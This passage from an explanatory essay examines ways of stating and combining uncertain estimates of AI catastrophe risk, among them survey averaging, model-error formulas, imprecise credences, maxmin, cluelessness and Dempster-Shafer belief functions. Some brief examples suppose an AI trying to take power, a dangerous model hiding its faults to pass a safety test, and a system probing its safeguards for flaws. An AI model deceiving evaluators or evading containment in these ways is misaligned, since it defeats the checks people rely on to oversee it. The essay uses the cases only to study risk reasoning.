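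Bates borrowed his method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when reasonable estimates suggest there should be many. He quotes an example from Alexander. If God tossed a coin and made ten billion alien civilisations for heads and none for tails, the average number would be five billion, but we shouldn't be surprised to see none. This is right, because a high average number of civilisations doesn't make it highly probable that any exist. But the probability that any exist is 50%, which is the mean of 100% and 0%. Risks of catastrophe are already probabilities, so their mean is the probability of catastrophe and the same puzzle doesn't arise.

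The case for the geometric mean is better when the numbers are several people's forecasts of the same thing, because it has often done well at combining forecasts. Bates's results can be read this way, as a summary of what a community believes. But then they don't describe a set of worlds we might be living in, so we can't conclude that we probably live in one with a risk below 3%. He says the weakest part of the argument is treating a survey of the community as a reliable distribution of the risk.

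The random mixing also lowers the result. Suppose one person gives 90% to both of two steps and another gives 10% to both. Their estimates of the overall risk are 81% and 1%, with a mean of 41%. Mixing their answers adds two combinations that neither person believes in, each giving 9%, and the mean falls to 25%. Bates acknowledged that his method is very sensitive to such links between the steps. In his survey, keeping each person's answers together raises the ordinary mean from about 10% to about 17%.

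He was right, though, that the spread of possible risks can matter as much as the average. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a measure that costs 30 would prevent it. If the risk is 25%, you shouldn't buy the measure, and your expected loss is 25. Now suppose you could first find out whether the real risk was 1%, 9% or 81%, with 9% twice as likely as either of the others. You would buy the measure only at 81%, and your expected loss would fall to (1 + 9 + 9 + 30)/4, or about 12. The research would therefore be worth almost 13 units, but it would be worth nothing if you already knew the risk was exactly 25%. Bates recommended spending much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and especially on whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power. The self-described experts in his survey differed most from the other respondents on the question of containment.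 He didn't think a 1.6% risk was a reason to relax, since he would think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger if the operation had a 1.6% chance of killing him.

### When the model is wrong

So far, the average has covered only the models that a person has thought of. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave a general formula for model error, which works like the earlier sum that turned an inside view of 90% into 62%. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

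P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the probability of catastrophe that the argument gives, multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound, multiplied by the chance that it is unsound.

Ord and colleagues were mainly interested in reassuring calculations, such as those about whether the Large Hadron Collider could destroy the Earth. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. You think there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Your probability of catastrophe should then be just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not a harsh assumption.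 They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers in a large medical database would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

The same correction applies to very low estimates of AI risk. Thorstad's probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to one in five million. If there is a 1% chance that the argument behind that figure is unsound, and a 5% risk of catastrophe if it is, the probability rises to about 0.05%, which is 2,500 times as high. Defending one in five million as an all-things-considered estimate requires being extraordinarily sure that the argument is sound, or that the risk is very low even if it isn't.

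High estimates move in the other direction, but not nearly as far. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of catastrophe and has a 30% chance of being wrong. With a fallback of 5%, the result is

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 5% = 64.5%

With a fallback of 50%, it is

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%

Even a fallback of zero would lower the result only to 63%, and a fallback above 90% would raise it above 90%. To get from 90% to below 10%, a person would have to think the model is at least 89% likely to be wrong and have a fallback close to zero. So "nobody can predict the future of AI that well" supports a low number only if the fallback is also low.

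Ord and colleagues suggest a breakdown that can produce the 30%. An argument can fail because its background theory is inadequate, the theory is badly applied to the case, or the calculation contains a slip. In an argument about AI, the theory might be that capable systems with goals tend to seek power, and the application might be a list of steps like Carlsmith's. If someone gives the theory a 90% chance of being adequate, the application an 80% chance of being adequate if the theory is, and the calculation a 99% chance of being correct, the whole argument has about a 71% chance of being sound. Slips in the calculation hardly matter here compared with the other two problems, though they can be a large part of the problem in an argument about a particle accelerator.

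A second, independent argument would help, because if each had a 30% chance of being unsound, there would be only a 9% chance that both were. But most arguments for an AI catastrophe share assumptions about how AI systems will come to have goals, and most arguments against it share assumptions about how gradually AI will improve. An error in one of these assumptions would make several arguments unsound at once.

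### The fallback

The formula requires a probability of catastrophe on the assumption that one's best argument is wrong, and it's not clear where anyone could get one. Ord and colleagues say this probability is generally even harder to evaluate than the chance that the argument is flawed. The history of technology suggests a value near zero. The superforecasters in the tournament would suggest 0.38%, and the typical AI researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey would suggest 10%. Someone who claims to know nothing might say 50%. Other people's estimates are also less useful here than they seem, because they may be based on the same argument that one is assuming to be wrong.

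How the argument fails also matters. The risk is lower if the argument is wrong because alignment turns out to be easier than expected, but it could be higher if AI develops in a way nobody foresaw. A commenter on *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* said that being unable to predict when and how people will build AGI made them more pessimistic, since it seems hard to align a system when you can't predict even basic things about it.

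Some people avoid choosing a fallback by counting everything they can't model as "no catastrophe". In the example, this turns 90% into 63%. Ngo admits that he and others often do something similar, adding the Knightian share to the "false" side of whichever claim they think has the burden of proof. He calls the practice unprincipled. Someone who thought the burden of proof was on the claim that AI will be safe could count the same 30% as "catastrophe" and get 93%.

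A Bayesian can answer that the fallback is one more uncertain quantity to average over. If the fallback has its own 30% chance of being wrong, the unsupported part of the total shrinks from 30% to 9%, and another fallback with the same chance of being wrong shrinks it to 2.7%. But this works only if the 30% can be trusted, and it is no better supported than the original fallback.

In some decisions the gap doesn't matter. If a measure is worth taking whenever the risk is above 50%, a person with the 90% model should support it whatever the fallback, because their overall estimate can't be lower than 63%. If it is worth taking only when the risk is above 70%, the decision depends on whether the fallback is above or below about 23%. Someone who sees no grounds for placing the fallback above or below 23% could keep the whole range from 63% to 93%, but would then need a rule for making decisions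 with a range.

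## Should forecasters give a range instead of a point?

A researcher who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe "between 1% and 30%" could mean different things. She might be describing how much her answers vary from day to day, as Christiano did with his 33%, 50% and 66%. Or she might have several models, with the most optimistic giving a risk of 1% and the most pessimistic 30%. In both cases she can still get a single credence by averaging her answers or weighting her models, and the range only adds information about it.

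A forecaster who gives a range might also mean that her evidence doesn't favour any number in it over the others, and that she has no weights for averaging them. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence and represent it with a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion and together stand for one person's beliefs.

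Only an imprecise credence departs from standard Bayesian theory, and the departure affects how people choose. Suppose the researcher can buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 in the event of catastrophe, and that the holder could collect. If she is averaging over models, there is one price at which she would either buy or sell. If her credence is imprecise, she will buy for less than $1 and sell for more than $30, but at $15 she may have no preference. She doesn't consider the ticket and the $15 equally good, because then an extra dollar on one side would give her a preference, and she can remain undecided after the dollar is added.

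### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known argument for taking such states of mind seriously comes from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You win a prize if you draw a colour you bet on.

| Bet | Lowest possible chance of winning | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
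| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", apparently because they prefer known odds to unknown ones. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, the first choice requires r > b, and the second requires b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r. So these people can't simply have precise credences that they find hard to put into words.

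It's less clear that people are right to avoid unknown odds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some experiments have found this aversion to be rarer than people usually assume, and the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein think it comes from a habit of suspicion. In ordinary life, a person who offers you a bet often knows something you don't, or can change the odds. A Bayesian who suspected a rigged urn could make the same choices. Hill also reports that people tend to prefer the urn whose contents they don't know when there are ten possible colours instead of two.

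The statistician Peter Walley and the philosopher James Joyce base their case for sets of probabilities on evidence rather than on how people bet. Elga (2010) illustrates their view in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* before arguing against it. In his example, a stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. You have no statistics, theory or symmetry to tell you how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, and more computing power wouldn't help. Walley holds that when there is so little evidence, beliefs should be indeterminate to reflect the lack of information. Joyce calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

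A Bayesian can answer that the resilience of a probability already reflects how much evidence a person has. But on this view, Anna, who knew nothing about the safety test, and Ben, who had seen 98 results, should accept the same odds on the next result. Anyone who thinks Anna has reason to be more careful with that bet needs more than one probability to explain why.

### Choosing by the worst case

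To make decisions with a set of probabilities, people also need a decision rule. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the maxmin rule. You calculate each option's expected value under every probability in your set, note the lowest, and choose the option whose lowest value is highest. In Ellsberg's urn, this means betting on red rather than black (a lowest chance of winning of 1/3 against 0) and on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow" (2/3 against 1/3), as many people do.

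To see what the rule implies for AI, suppose that the risk of a catastrophe is between 1% and 30%, that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and that a policy would halve the risk but cause a loss of 5 units itself. The expected loss is 100 times the risk without the policy, and 5 plus 50 times the original risk with it.

| Option | Expected loss at 1% | At 10% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
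| No policy | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| Policy | 5.5 | 10 | 20 |
| Policy that also does 20 units of harm | 25.5 | 30 | 40 |

A person with a point estimate of 10% would be indifferent between adopting the policy and doing nothing. Someone who uses maxmin would adopt it, because its worst expected loss is 20, compared with 30 for doing nothing.

Now suppose the policy might itself do harm, of unknown size up to 20, for example by pushing AI development into the hands of less careful companies. The policy's worst expected loss rises to 40, and the same person should now reject it. Any possible harm above 10 would reverse the decision, even if nobody has a particular reason to expect that harm. If someone then points out that doing nothing might also have side effects, with harm of up to 15, the worst expected loss without the policy rises to 45 and the person should accept the policy again.

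Under maxmin, the decision depends on which harms people have thought to include. Two officials could agree about the risk of catastrophe, use the same rule, and reach opposite conclusions because one had spent longer imagining what might go wrong with the policy. Most of the range also has no effect on the decision. In the version without side effects, maxmin selects the policy whenever the top of the range is above 10%, whether the bottom is 1% or 9%.

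Other rules are less extreme. Leonid Hurwicz's ranks each option by a weighted average of its best and worst expected values. With equal weights, the policy without side effects has a loss of 12.75, compared with 15.5 for doing nothing. But someone still has to choose the weights. Walley and others defend a unanimity rule, which ranks one option above another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. Hardly anyone objects to the choices this rule makes, but it doesn't settle this case because the policy is worse than doing nothing at 1% and better at 30%.

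### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks no rule can rescue imprecise credences. He imagines someone whose credence that it will rain tomorrow is the range from 10% to 80%. She cares only about money and knows she will be offered two bets, one immediately after the other.

Bet A: she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.

Bet B: she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Someone whose credence in rain ranges from 10% to 80% is offered bet A and then bet B. If she takes both, she is certain to gain $5. A person with a precise credence will always take at least one, because A is worth taking when rain is less than 60% likely and B when it is more than 40% likely. Her range extends below 40% and above 60%, so under many of the rules philosophers have proposed, she may refuse both bets and give up a certain $5.

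She could avoid this by betting according to the midpoint of her range, 45%. But then she would value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, and evidence too vague to support a credence of 45% is surely too vague to support that price. She could instead let her range shrink to 60–80% when she refuses A, so that she then accepts B. But her opinion about the weather would then change merely because she had turned down a bet, which Elga compares to becoming confident of rain because you have put on a poncho.

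She could also plan to accept B if she refuses A. Elga replies that when she is offered B, she stands to win or lose exactly the same sums as someone who was never offered A, and she cares only about money. He can't see why refusing B should be irrational for her but not for the other person.

Several people have defended her. The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted that a rational person might refuse both bets. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that a person with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* also argues that Elga does not prove his case. In a 2026 forum discussion with the same title as Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a commenter objected that anyone who knows the second bet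 is coming should consider the two together. He said he would decline a stranger's offer of 2:1 odds on one of two unfamiliar sports teams, but would accept if he could also have 2:1 odds on the other.

Maxmin works in much this way, as *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) concedes. Elga had originally counted it among the rules that allow a person to refuse both bets. But a person who looks ahead knows that she will want B if she has accepted A, since B then guarantees her the $5, and that she will otherwise refuse B and get nothing. So she accepts both. Elga's bets are still a problem for people who judge proposals one at a time under a more permissive rule, as many committees do.

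### Evidence that widens the range

Elga also objected that people who follow maxmin will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. This problem is closely connected to dilation, in which learning something widens a range.

Imagine a forecaster who is exactly 10% confident that a new AI model is dangerous. Safe models pass a certain safety test half the time. Dangerous models might fail it, or might hide their faults and pass, and all the forecaster can say is that a dangerous model's chance of passing is between 20% and 100%. If the model passes, the probability that it is dangerous could be as low as

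(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 4.3%

or, with 1 in place of 0.2, as high as 18.2%. If the model fails, the same calculation gives a range from 0% to 15.1%. The forecaster started with a precise 10% and will finish with a wide range whatever the result. Each probability in the set obeys the martingale property, so its possible later values still average 10%, but the forecaster knows in advance that the range will widen.

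Suppose releasing the model would gain 1 unit if it is safe and lose 7 if it is dangerous. Before the test, releasing it is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 7 = 0.2 units. Releasing it has negative expected value if the chance of danger is above 12.5%, and after either test result the top of the range is above that. A forecaster who uses maxmin would therefore release the model without a test but never after one, and should give up as much as 0.2 units to avoid seeing the result of a free test.

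Defenders of imprecise credences can say that the widening is reasonable. How well dangerous models hide their faults didn't matter before the test, but nobody can interpret a result without taking a view on that question. Bradley's doctoral thesis defended sets of probabilities against the "so-called problem of dilation". The range alone also omits some of the forecaster's beliefs, such as that a pass is alarming only if dangerous models are good at hiding their faults. These arguments explain fairly well why the forecaster's beliefs become less precise, but they don't make it sensible to pay to avoid a safety test, and that result counts heavily against maxmin as a rule for deciding about AI. Hill points out that such drawbacks have to be weighed against the advantage of letting the quality of the evidence affect decisions, and that some economists think the advantage is greater.

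### Soares against maxmin

Nate Soares, who gave the highest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, has argued that maxmin isn't even a good way to be cautious. In one of his examples, you know that one of two tennis players would beat the other 99 times out of 100, but you have no idea which. A bookmaker offers you 2:1 odds on either player. If you bet $1 on one at random, you gain 50 cents on average. But if you use maxmin with a range from 1% to 99%, you assume that whichever player you pick is the weaker one, so you expect to lose 97 cents and refuse. If the match is already over and your range runs from 0% to 100%, you would refuse even at odds of a billion to one.

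People who use maxmin still gamble as freely as anyone else when the odds are known. Soares describes a game in which they would turn down a gain of $2 or $10 for a gamble that has a 99% chance of losing $1,000, because the rare win makes the gamble's worst-case expected value slightly higher. In the policy example, if everyone agreed that the risk of catastrophe was exactly 9%, a person using maxmin would reject the policy that has no side effects, because the expected loss is 9 without it and 9.5 with it.

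Soares thinks caution belongs in how we value the outcomes. Someone who believes a loss of 100 badly understates how terrible a catastrophe would be can count it as 300. The policy is then worth adopting even at a risk of 5%, since the expected loss is 12.5 with it and 15 without it.

Soares also denies that maxmin captures anything that Bayesian theory can't, and describes two Bayesians who would make the same choices. Paranoid Perry is certain that nature will settle every ambiguous question against him after he has chosen. Cautious Caul believes that all the worlds in his range exist, and cares only about the one with the worst odds. Soares concludes that if their outlooks seem bizarre, the maxmin rule should too. He agrees, however, that we should expect the worst when there really is an opponent. That could justify worst-case reasoning about an AI system that is looking for a flaw in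 its safeguards, but not about how hard alignment is, since no opponent sets that difficulty.

### Where the ends come from

People give ranges because choosing 10% over 9% or 11% seems arbitrary. But a range requires choosing two numbers, and it's no easier to justify 1% to 30% over 0.5% to 35%. Some philosophers suggest letting the ends be vague. This describes our ignorance better, but when a policy depends on whether the risk is above a cutoff, we still need to know whether the range crosses it.

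It may also be unclear what the width of a range expresses. If you know nothing about an urn of black and white balls, the obvious range for drawing black is 0% to 100%. With that range, a person using maxmin would rather bet on black from an urn known to hold one black ball and 99 white ones than from this one. This seems absurdly cautious, so she might use 40% to 60% instead. But Hill asks whether she has narrowed the range because she believes something about the urn, or only because she is willing to live with more uncertainty. We can't tell from her choices, because under maxmin a more uncertainty-averse person is one with a wider range.

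In public decisions, we usually want experts to supply the facts and the public or its representatives to supply the values. If one expert says 1–30% and another says 5–15%, they may have read the evidence differently, or one of them may be more cautious. A government that uses their ranges to choose a policy could adopt an expert's level of caution without knowing it.

Hill's own approach uses several nested ranges, each held with a different degree of confidence. A forecaster might have some confidence that the risk is 5–15%, more that it is 1–30%, and a great deal that it is 0.1–60%. When more is at stake, we should require more confidence and use a wider range. This separates the forecaster's beliefs from the decision-maker's caution, but the decision can depend on exactly how much confidence someone requires. If the policy could cause up to 20 units of harm, a person using maxmin would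 reject it on either of the two narrower ranges but adopt it on the widest, where its worst expected loss is 55, compared with 60 for doing nothing.

### DiGiovanni against best guesses

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni thinks that when a wide range leaves us unable to rank two options, people who want to do the most good for everyone, anywhere and at any time, aren't justified in going with their best guess. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he starts from the fact that we can't conceive of many of the futures our actions might affect. He argues that because we also can't trust our intuitions to have accounted for those futures accurately enough, any expected value we calculate should include them and be imprecise.

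*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) restates the argument in three steps. First, we are justified in preferring one action to another on impartial grounds only if we have reason to expect that a vastly better reasoner with our evidence would judge the preferred action's total consequences to be better. Second, if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we can't say how that reasoner would compare them. Third, our understanding of any action's consequences across the whole future is that coarse. So impartial altruists have no justification for preferring any action to any other.

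In the policy example, suppose the unforeseen effects could be anything from 20 units of harm to 20 units of benefit. The policy's net value would then range from a loss of 24.5, if existential risk is 1% and the unforeseen effects are at their worst, to a gain of 30, if the risk is 30% and they are at their best. DiGiovanni argues that we can't ignore the unforeseen effects and count only the part we understand, because not knowing whether they are good or bad overall doesn't make them balance exactly. Each new consequence we discover should also change what we expect of those still undiscovered, in ways that are hard to add up.

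DiGiovanni thinks that impartial concern for the future, one of the main reasons people give for working on existential risk, doesn't support this work over the alternatives. He doesn't conclude that nothing matters. People can still follow rules such as honesty, or act out of compassion, and someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe for the sake of people they know isn't relying on a judgement about the whole future. *Cluelessness* asks Carlsmith and others who have tried to justify mainstream work on existential risk to spell out their reasoning much more carefully. It also raises the possibility that people should save their resources until they understand the situation better.

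One common reply is that we have to choose something. DiGiovanni accepts this, but says that being forced to choose doesn't give us an impartial reason to choose one thing over another. A commenter under the post replied that even if the argument is right, it doesn't make any other action look better than the one we already preferred, so we may as well carry on. This is a good practical reply if we have no other values, but if we do, they might favour a quite different action once we no longer have impartial reasons to guide us.

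Lewis, who proposed stating how resilient estimates are, has suggested that we have some reason to follow our intuitions if they are even slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni replies that we have no direct evidence that they are better than chance on questions about the whole future, and that the possibilities we think of may be a biased sample. Successful short-term forecasts are weak evidence that our intuitions are reliable, but he sees no principled way to weigh this evidence against these doubts.

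*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that DiGiovanni moves from saying that a question is very hard to saying that nobody could form a reasonable judgement about it, however carefully they investigated. The essay calls it "wildly premature" to close off inquiry in this way. Ngo raised the related problem that we also lack precise models and overlook possibilities in everyday decisions, yet we aren't clueless about those. DiGiovanni answers that we become clueless when the comparison between options depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details of our model. He thinks this usually doesn't happen in everyday decisions but does in decisions about the whole future.

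Choosing the ends of a range is still a problem, because careful people can disagree about which choices are arbitrary. Someone who thinks the evidence supports a risk of at least 15%, and that the policy's unforeseen harms can't exceed 2 units, will find that the policy does more good than harm under every probability in their set. They and DiGiovanni would each have to defend their view of whether ruling out larger harms was justified.

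## Do separate figures for belief and plausibility say more than a probability?

A forecaster who gives a range of 1–30% doesn't tell us how much of her uncertainty comes from conflicting evidence and how much from having hardly any evidence. Lohn, a senior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed in May 2026 that experts state the two separately. He borrows his method from Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statistician Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer developed in a book in 1976. Pichon's *Introduction to belief functions* (2025) lists medicine, defence and risk analysis among the fields where people have since applied the theory.

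### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

Lohn explains the idea with a murder trial. Mrs Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard. If she is reliable, he did it. If she isn't, her accusation is not evidence either way. Her testimony therefore gives 80% support to his guilt and none to his innocence, and the remaining 20% is ignorance.

Ordinary probability theory requires the jury to divide that 20% between guilt and innocence. Dempster-Shafer theory lets them leave it undivided. For an AI catastrophe, Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1:

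[certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, ignorance]

Belief, in the technical sense, is the first number. Plausibility is the first plus the third, or everything except the evidence against.

In Lohn's example of the die, you have seen one star and two blanks, and three faces are hidden. The triplet for rolling a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], which gives

belief = 1/6, or 17%

plausibility = 1/6 + 3/6 = 4/6, or 67%

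Lohn would put the probability at 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star. In general, he divides the evidence for an outcome by all the evidence for and against it, leaving out the ignorance.

Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, give an engineering example of why someone might want to keep ignorance separate from probability. One of three components has caused a machine to fail. An expert thinks there is a 30% chance that it was the first, and knows nothing about the other two. Splitting the remaining 70% evenly would give each of them 35%, a more precise figure than the expert's knowledge supports. Dempster-Shafer theory lets the expert assign 70% to "the second or the third" without dividing it between them.

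### Two groups with the same belief

Lohn's main example uses the sceptics and the concerned group from the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. He takes their probabilities of an AI catastrophe to be 0.1% and 25%, and shows that both groups could have the same belief.

| Group | Certainty of catastrophe | Certainty of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
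|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

If these were their real views, the groups would agree that there is almost no evidence that a catastrophe will happen. They would disagree about how much evidence there is that it won't, and about how much they don't know. More argument about how an AI might take over would then do little to reduce their disagreement.

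But Lohn shows only that this is possible. Nobody asked the participants for triplets, and he thinks the reasons they gave suggest that their beliefs did differ. The concerned group's evidence for a catastrophe was that more intelligent species had sometimes wiped out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics' evidence against one was that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

A single person's probability is just as ambiguous. An expert who says 25% might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], as if she had seen every face of the die and only the roll was uncertain. Or she might mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], where the ratio of evidence for to evidence against is the same but there is almost no evidence either way.

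### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another 20%, and neither admits to any ignorance. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. To combine them, Lohn multiplies each of the first expert's numbers by each of the second's:

both say catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03

both say no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

they contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

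Dempster's rule discards the contradictory 0.29 and scales up the rest to total 1, so the belief in catastrophe is 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Plausibility is also 4.2%, because there is no ignorance. A rule by Ron Yager counts the contradiction as ignorance instead, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2% because it treats them as independent evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely, which makes a stronger case together than either does alone. A Bayesian who started at 50% and treated each expert's odds as separate evidence would get the same answer. Ten experts who each said 20% would, by this method, bring the probability down to about one in a million.

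That would make sense if each expert had run a different experiment. But people who study AI risk read many of the same papers and talk to one another, so the second expert's doubts may largely repeat the first's. For experts who have judged the same evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which resembles averaging. It would give these two a combined estimate of about 17%.

The result also depends on what the experts mean by the other 85% and 80%. Lohn works through three possibilities. In the third, the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable, so multiplies their figures by 0.3 and counts the other 70% as ignorance.

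| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| As above, but the experts are 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| As above, but the experts are 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
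| As above, but the experts are 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

The experts' estimates stay at 15% and 20%, yet their combined belief can be anything from 3% to 32%, depending on the rule used to combine them. Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with such different results is an important shortcoming. Still, a government that averaged the two numbers would also be assuming something about what they meant and whether they were independent, probably without noticing.

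### Zadeh's two doctors

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1984. In Sentz and Ferson's account, one doctor thinks a patient has a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. A second doctor thinks there is a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. A tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, so the rule discards the others and assigns the tumour a probability of 100%.

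The same could happen with forecasts of AI. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that progress will stall, another is 99% sure that powerful AI will stay under human control, and each gives the remaining 1% to a takeover. Dempster's rule would give a takeover a belief of 100%. Yager's rule would give it a belief of 0.01% and count the rest as ignorance, which seems a much better description of what the two experts tell us.

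However, the absurd result depends on each doctor ruling out the other's diagnosis. Suppose each gives 98% to their favourite, 1% to a tumour and 1% to ignorance. Dempster's rule then gives a tumour only 1.5%, with 49% each for meningitis and concussion. So the example is mainly a warning against using the rule on people who won't admit that they might be wrong. But one percentage point of ignorance has lowered the figure for a tumour from 100% to 1.5%, and few experts could say whether their ignorance was 0% or 1%.

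### Pearl's sandwich

Lohn quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl as saying that belief and plausibility "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". The remark comes from *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Pearl 1990), which is otherwise very critical of the theory. Pearl adds that the available ways of combining evidence can't make use of this richness, and that simpler methods compete with them.

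His main criticism is that belief measures how likely the evidence is to prove a claim, not how likely the claim is to be true. In his example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter tosses a fair coin to choose his answer, so Paul has a 50% chance of winning whether the sandwich is ham or turkey.

In the technical sense, Paul's belief that he will win is zero, because he doesn't know what is in the sandwich and so neither heads nor tails would prove that he had won. Whether he learns that it is ham or turkey, one side of the coin would then prove that he had won, and his belief rises to 50%. So even before he hears the answer, he can be sure that it will raise his belief. If his belief were a probability, this would violate the martingale property. If he made decisions according to his belief, he might pay Mary to tell him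 what was in the sandwich, although the answer couldn't affect his chances of winning.

Pearl also denied that the gap between belief and plausibility is a reliable measure of ignorance, as Lohn takes it to be. In his example, one of three prisoners is guilty, and each is equally likely to be. The jailer tells the first prisoner, truthfully, that the second is innocent. If the first is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and we don't know which he would have preferred. So the probability that the first prisoner is guilty could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. Dempster's rule gives 50% for both belief and plausibility, which leaves no gap even though we still don't know the jailer's preference.

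Philippe Smets and Robert Kennes (2008) describe an approach that avoids the problem of the sandwich in *The transferable belief model*, first published in 1994. People use belief functions to represent what they think, but convert them into probabilities to make decisions. Smets's conversion divides ignorance evenly among the outcomes it covers. Paul would then put his chance of winning at 50% both before and after he learned about the sandwich, and wouldn't pay for the information. But decisions would once again depend on a single probability, and on how people calculate it from the triplet.

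### Back to a single probability

Lohn's conversion and Smets's give very different answers when there is little evidence.

| Triplet | Lohn's conversion | Even split of ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| The die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 33% | 42% |
| Sceptics: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.1% | 25% |
| Concerned group: [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 25% | 49.95% |
| An expert who knows almost nothing: [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 49.9% |
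| Slight evidence for, none against: [0.01, 0, 0.99] | 100% | 50.5% |

The last row is a serious problem for Lohn's conversion. An expert shouldn't be certain that a catastrophe will happen if they have found only one weak reason to expect it, have no evidence against it and admit to 99% ignorance. Lohn's formula gives this result because it depends only on the ratio of supporting to opposing evidence, however little of either there is.

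An even split avoids this, but like Alexander's 50% for someone who knows nothing, it depends on how we divide the outcomes. If we count two kinds of existential catastrophe instead of one, the 49.9% in the table becomes about 66%. The engineers in Sentz and Ferson's example wanted to avoid this kind of arbitrary choice.

Pearl also describes treating the triplet as evidence that changes an earlier probability. You multiply the odds of catastrophe by its plausibility and divide by the plausibility of no catastrophe. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], this means multiplying by 0.997/0.999, so a starting probability of 5% or 50% would barely change. This seems the most sensible of the three methods, because learning almost nothing shouldn't change your mind. But you still need a starting probability, which Dempster-Shafer theory doesn't supply.

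Lohn's point about the two groups still holds under a different conversion, but the triplets change. If ignorance is split evenly, [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001] gives 0.1% and [0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499] gives 25%, so the groups could still have the same belief. The sceptics would then be claiming only 0.1% ignorance, compared with 50% in Lohn's version. An analyst who knows only a group's probability therefore can't work out how much the group thinks it knows.

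### Asking two more questions

It would be better to ask people directly, but they may find a triplet as hard to provide as a probability. You can see that three of the die's six faces are hidden, but nobody knows how many possible outcomes there are for AI, so it's hard to say what 99.6% ignorance would be a percentage of. Lohn admits that both methods try to "quantify the unknowable". He adds that the new figures might be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities. But they might be more accurate if it is easier to judge an expert's reliability than the truth of what the expert says.

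Plausibility could also mislead the public. The expert who knows almost nothing assigns a plausibility of 99.7% to catastrophe, which would make an alarming headline, but 99.9% to there being no catastrophe. If large plausibility figures lead governments to act more aggressively, as Lohn thinks they might, the experts who know least will have the most influence.

These problems matter less if people answer his questions in words. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and that it won't. Ngo's sketch, which set aside a third for futures he couldn't picture, already has roughly this form.

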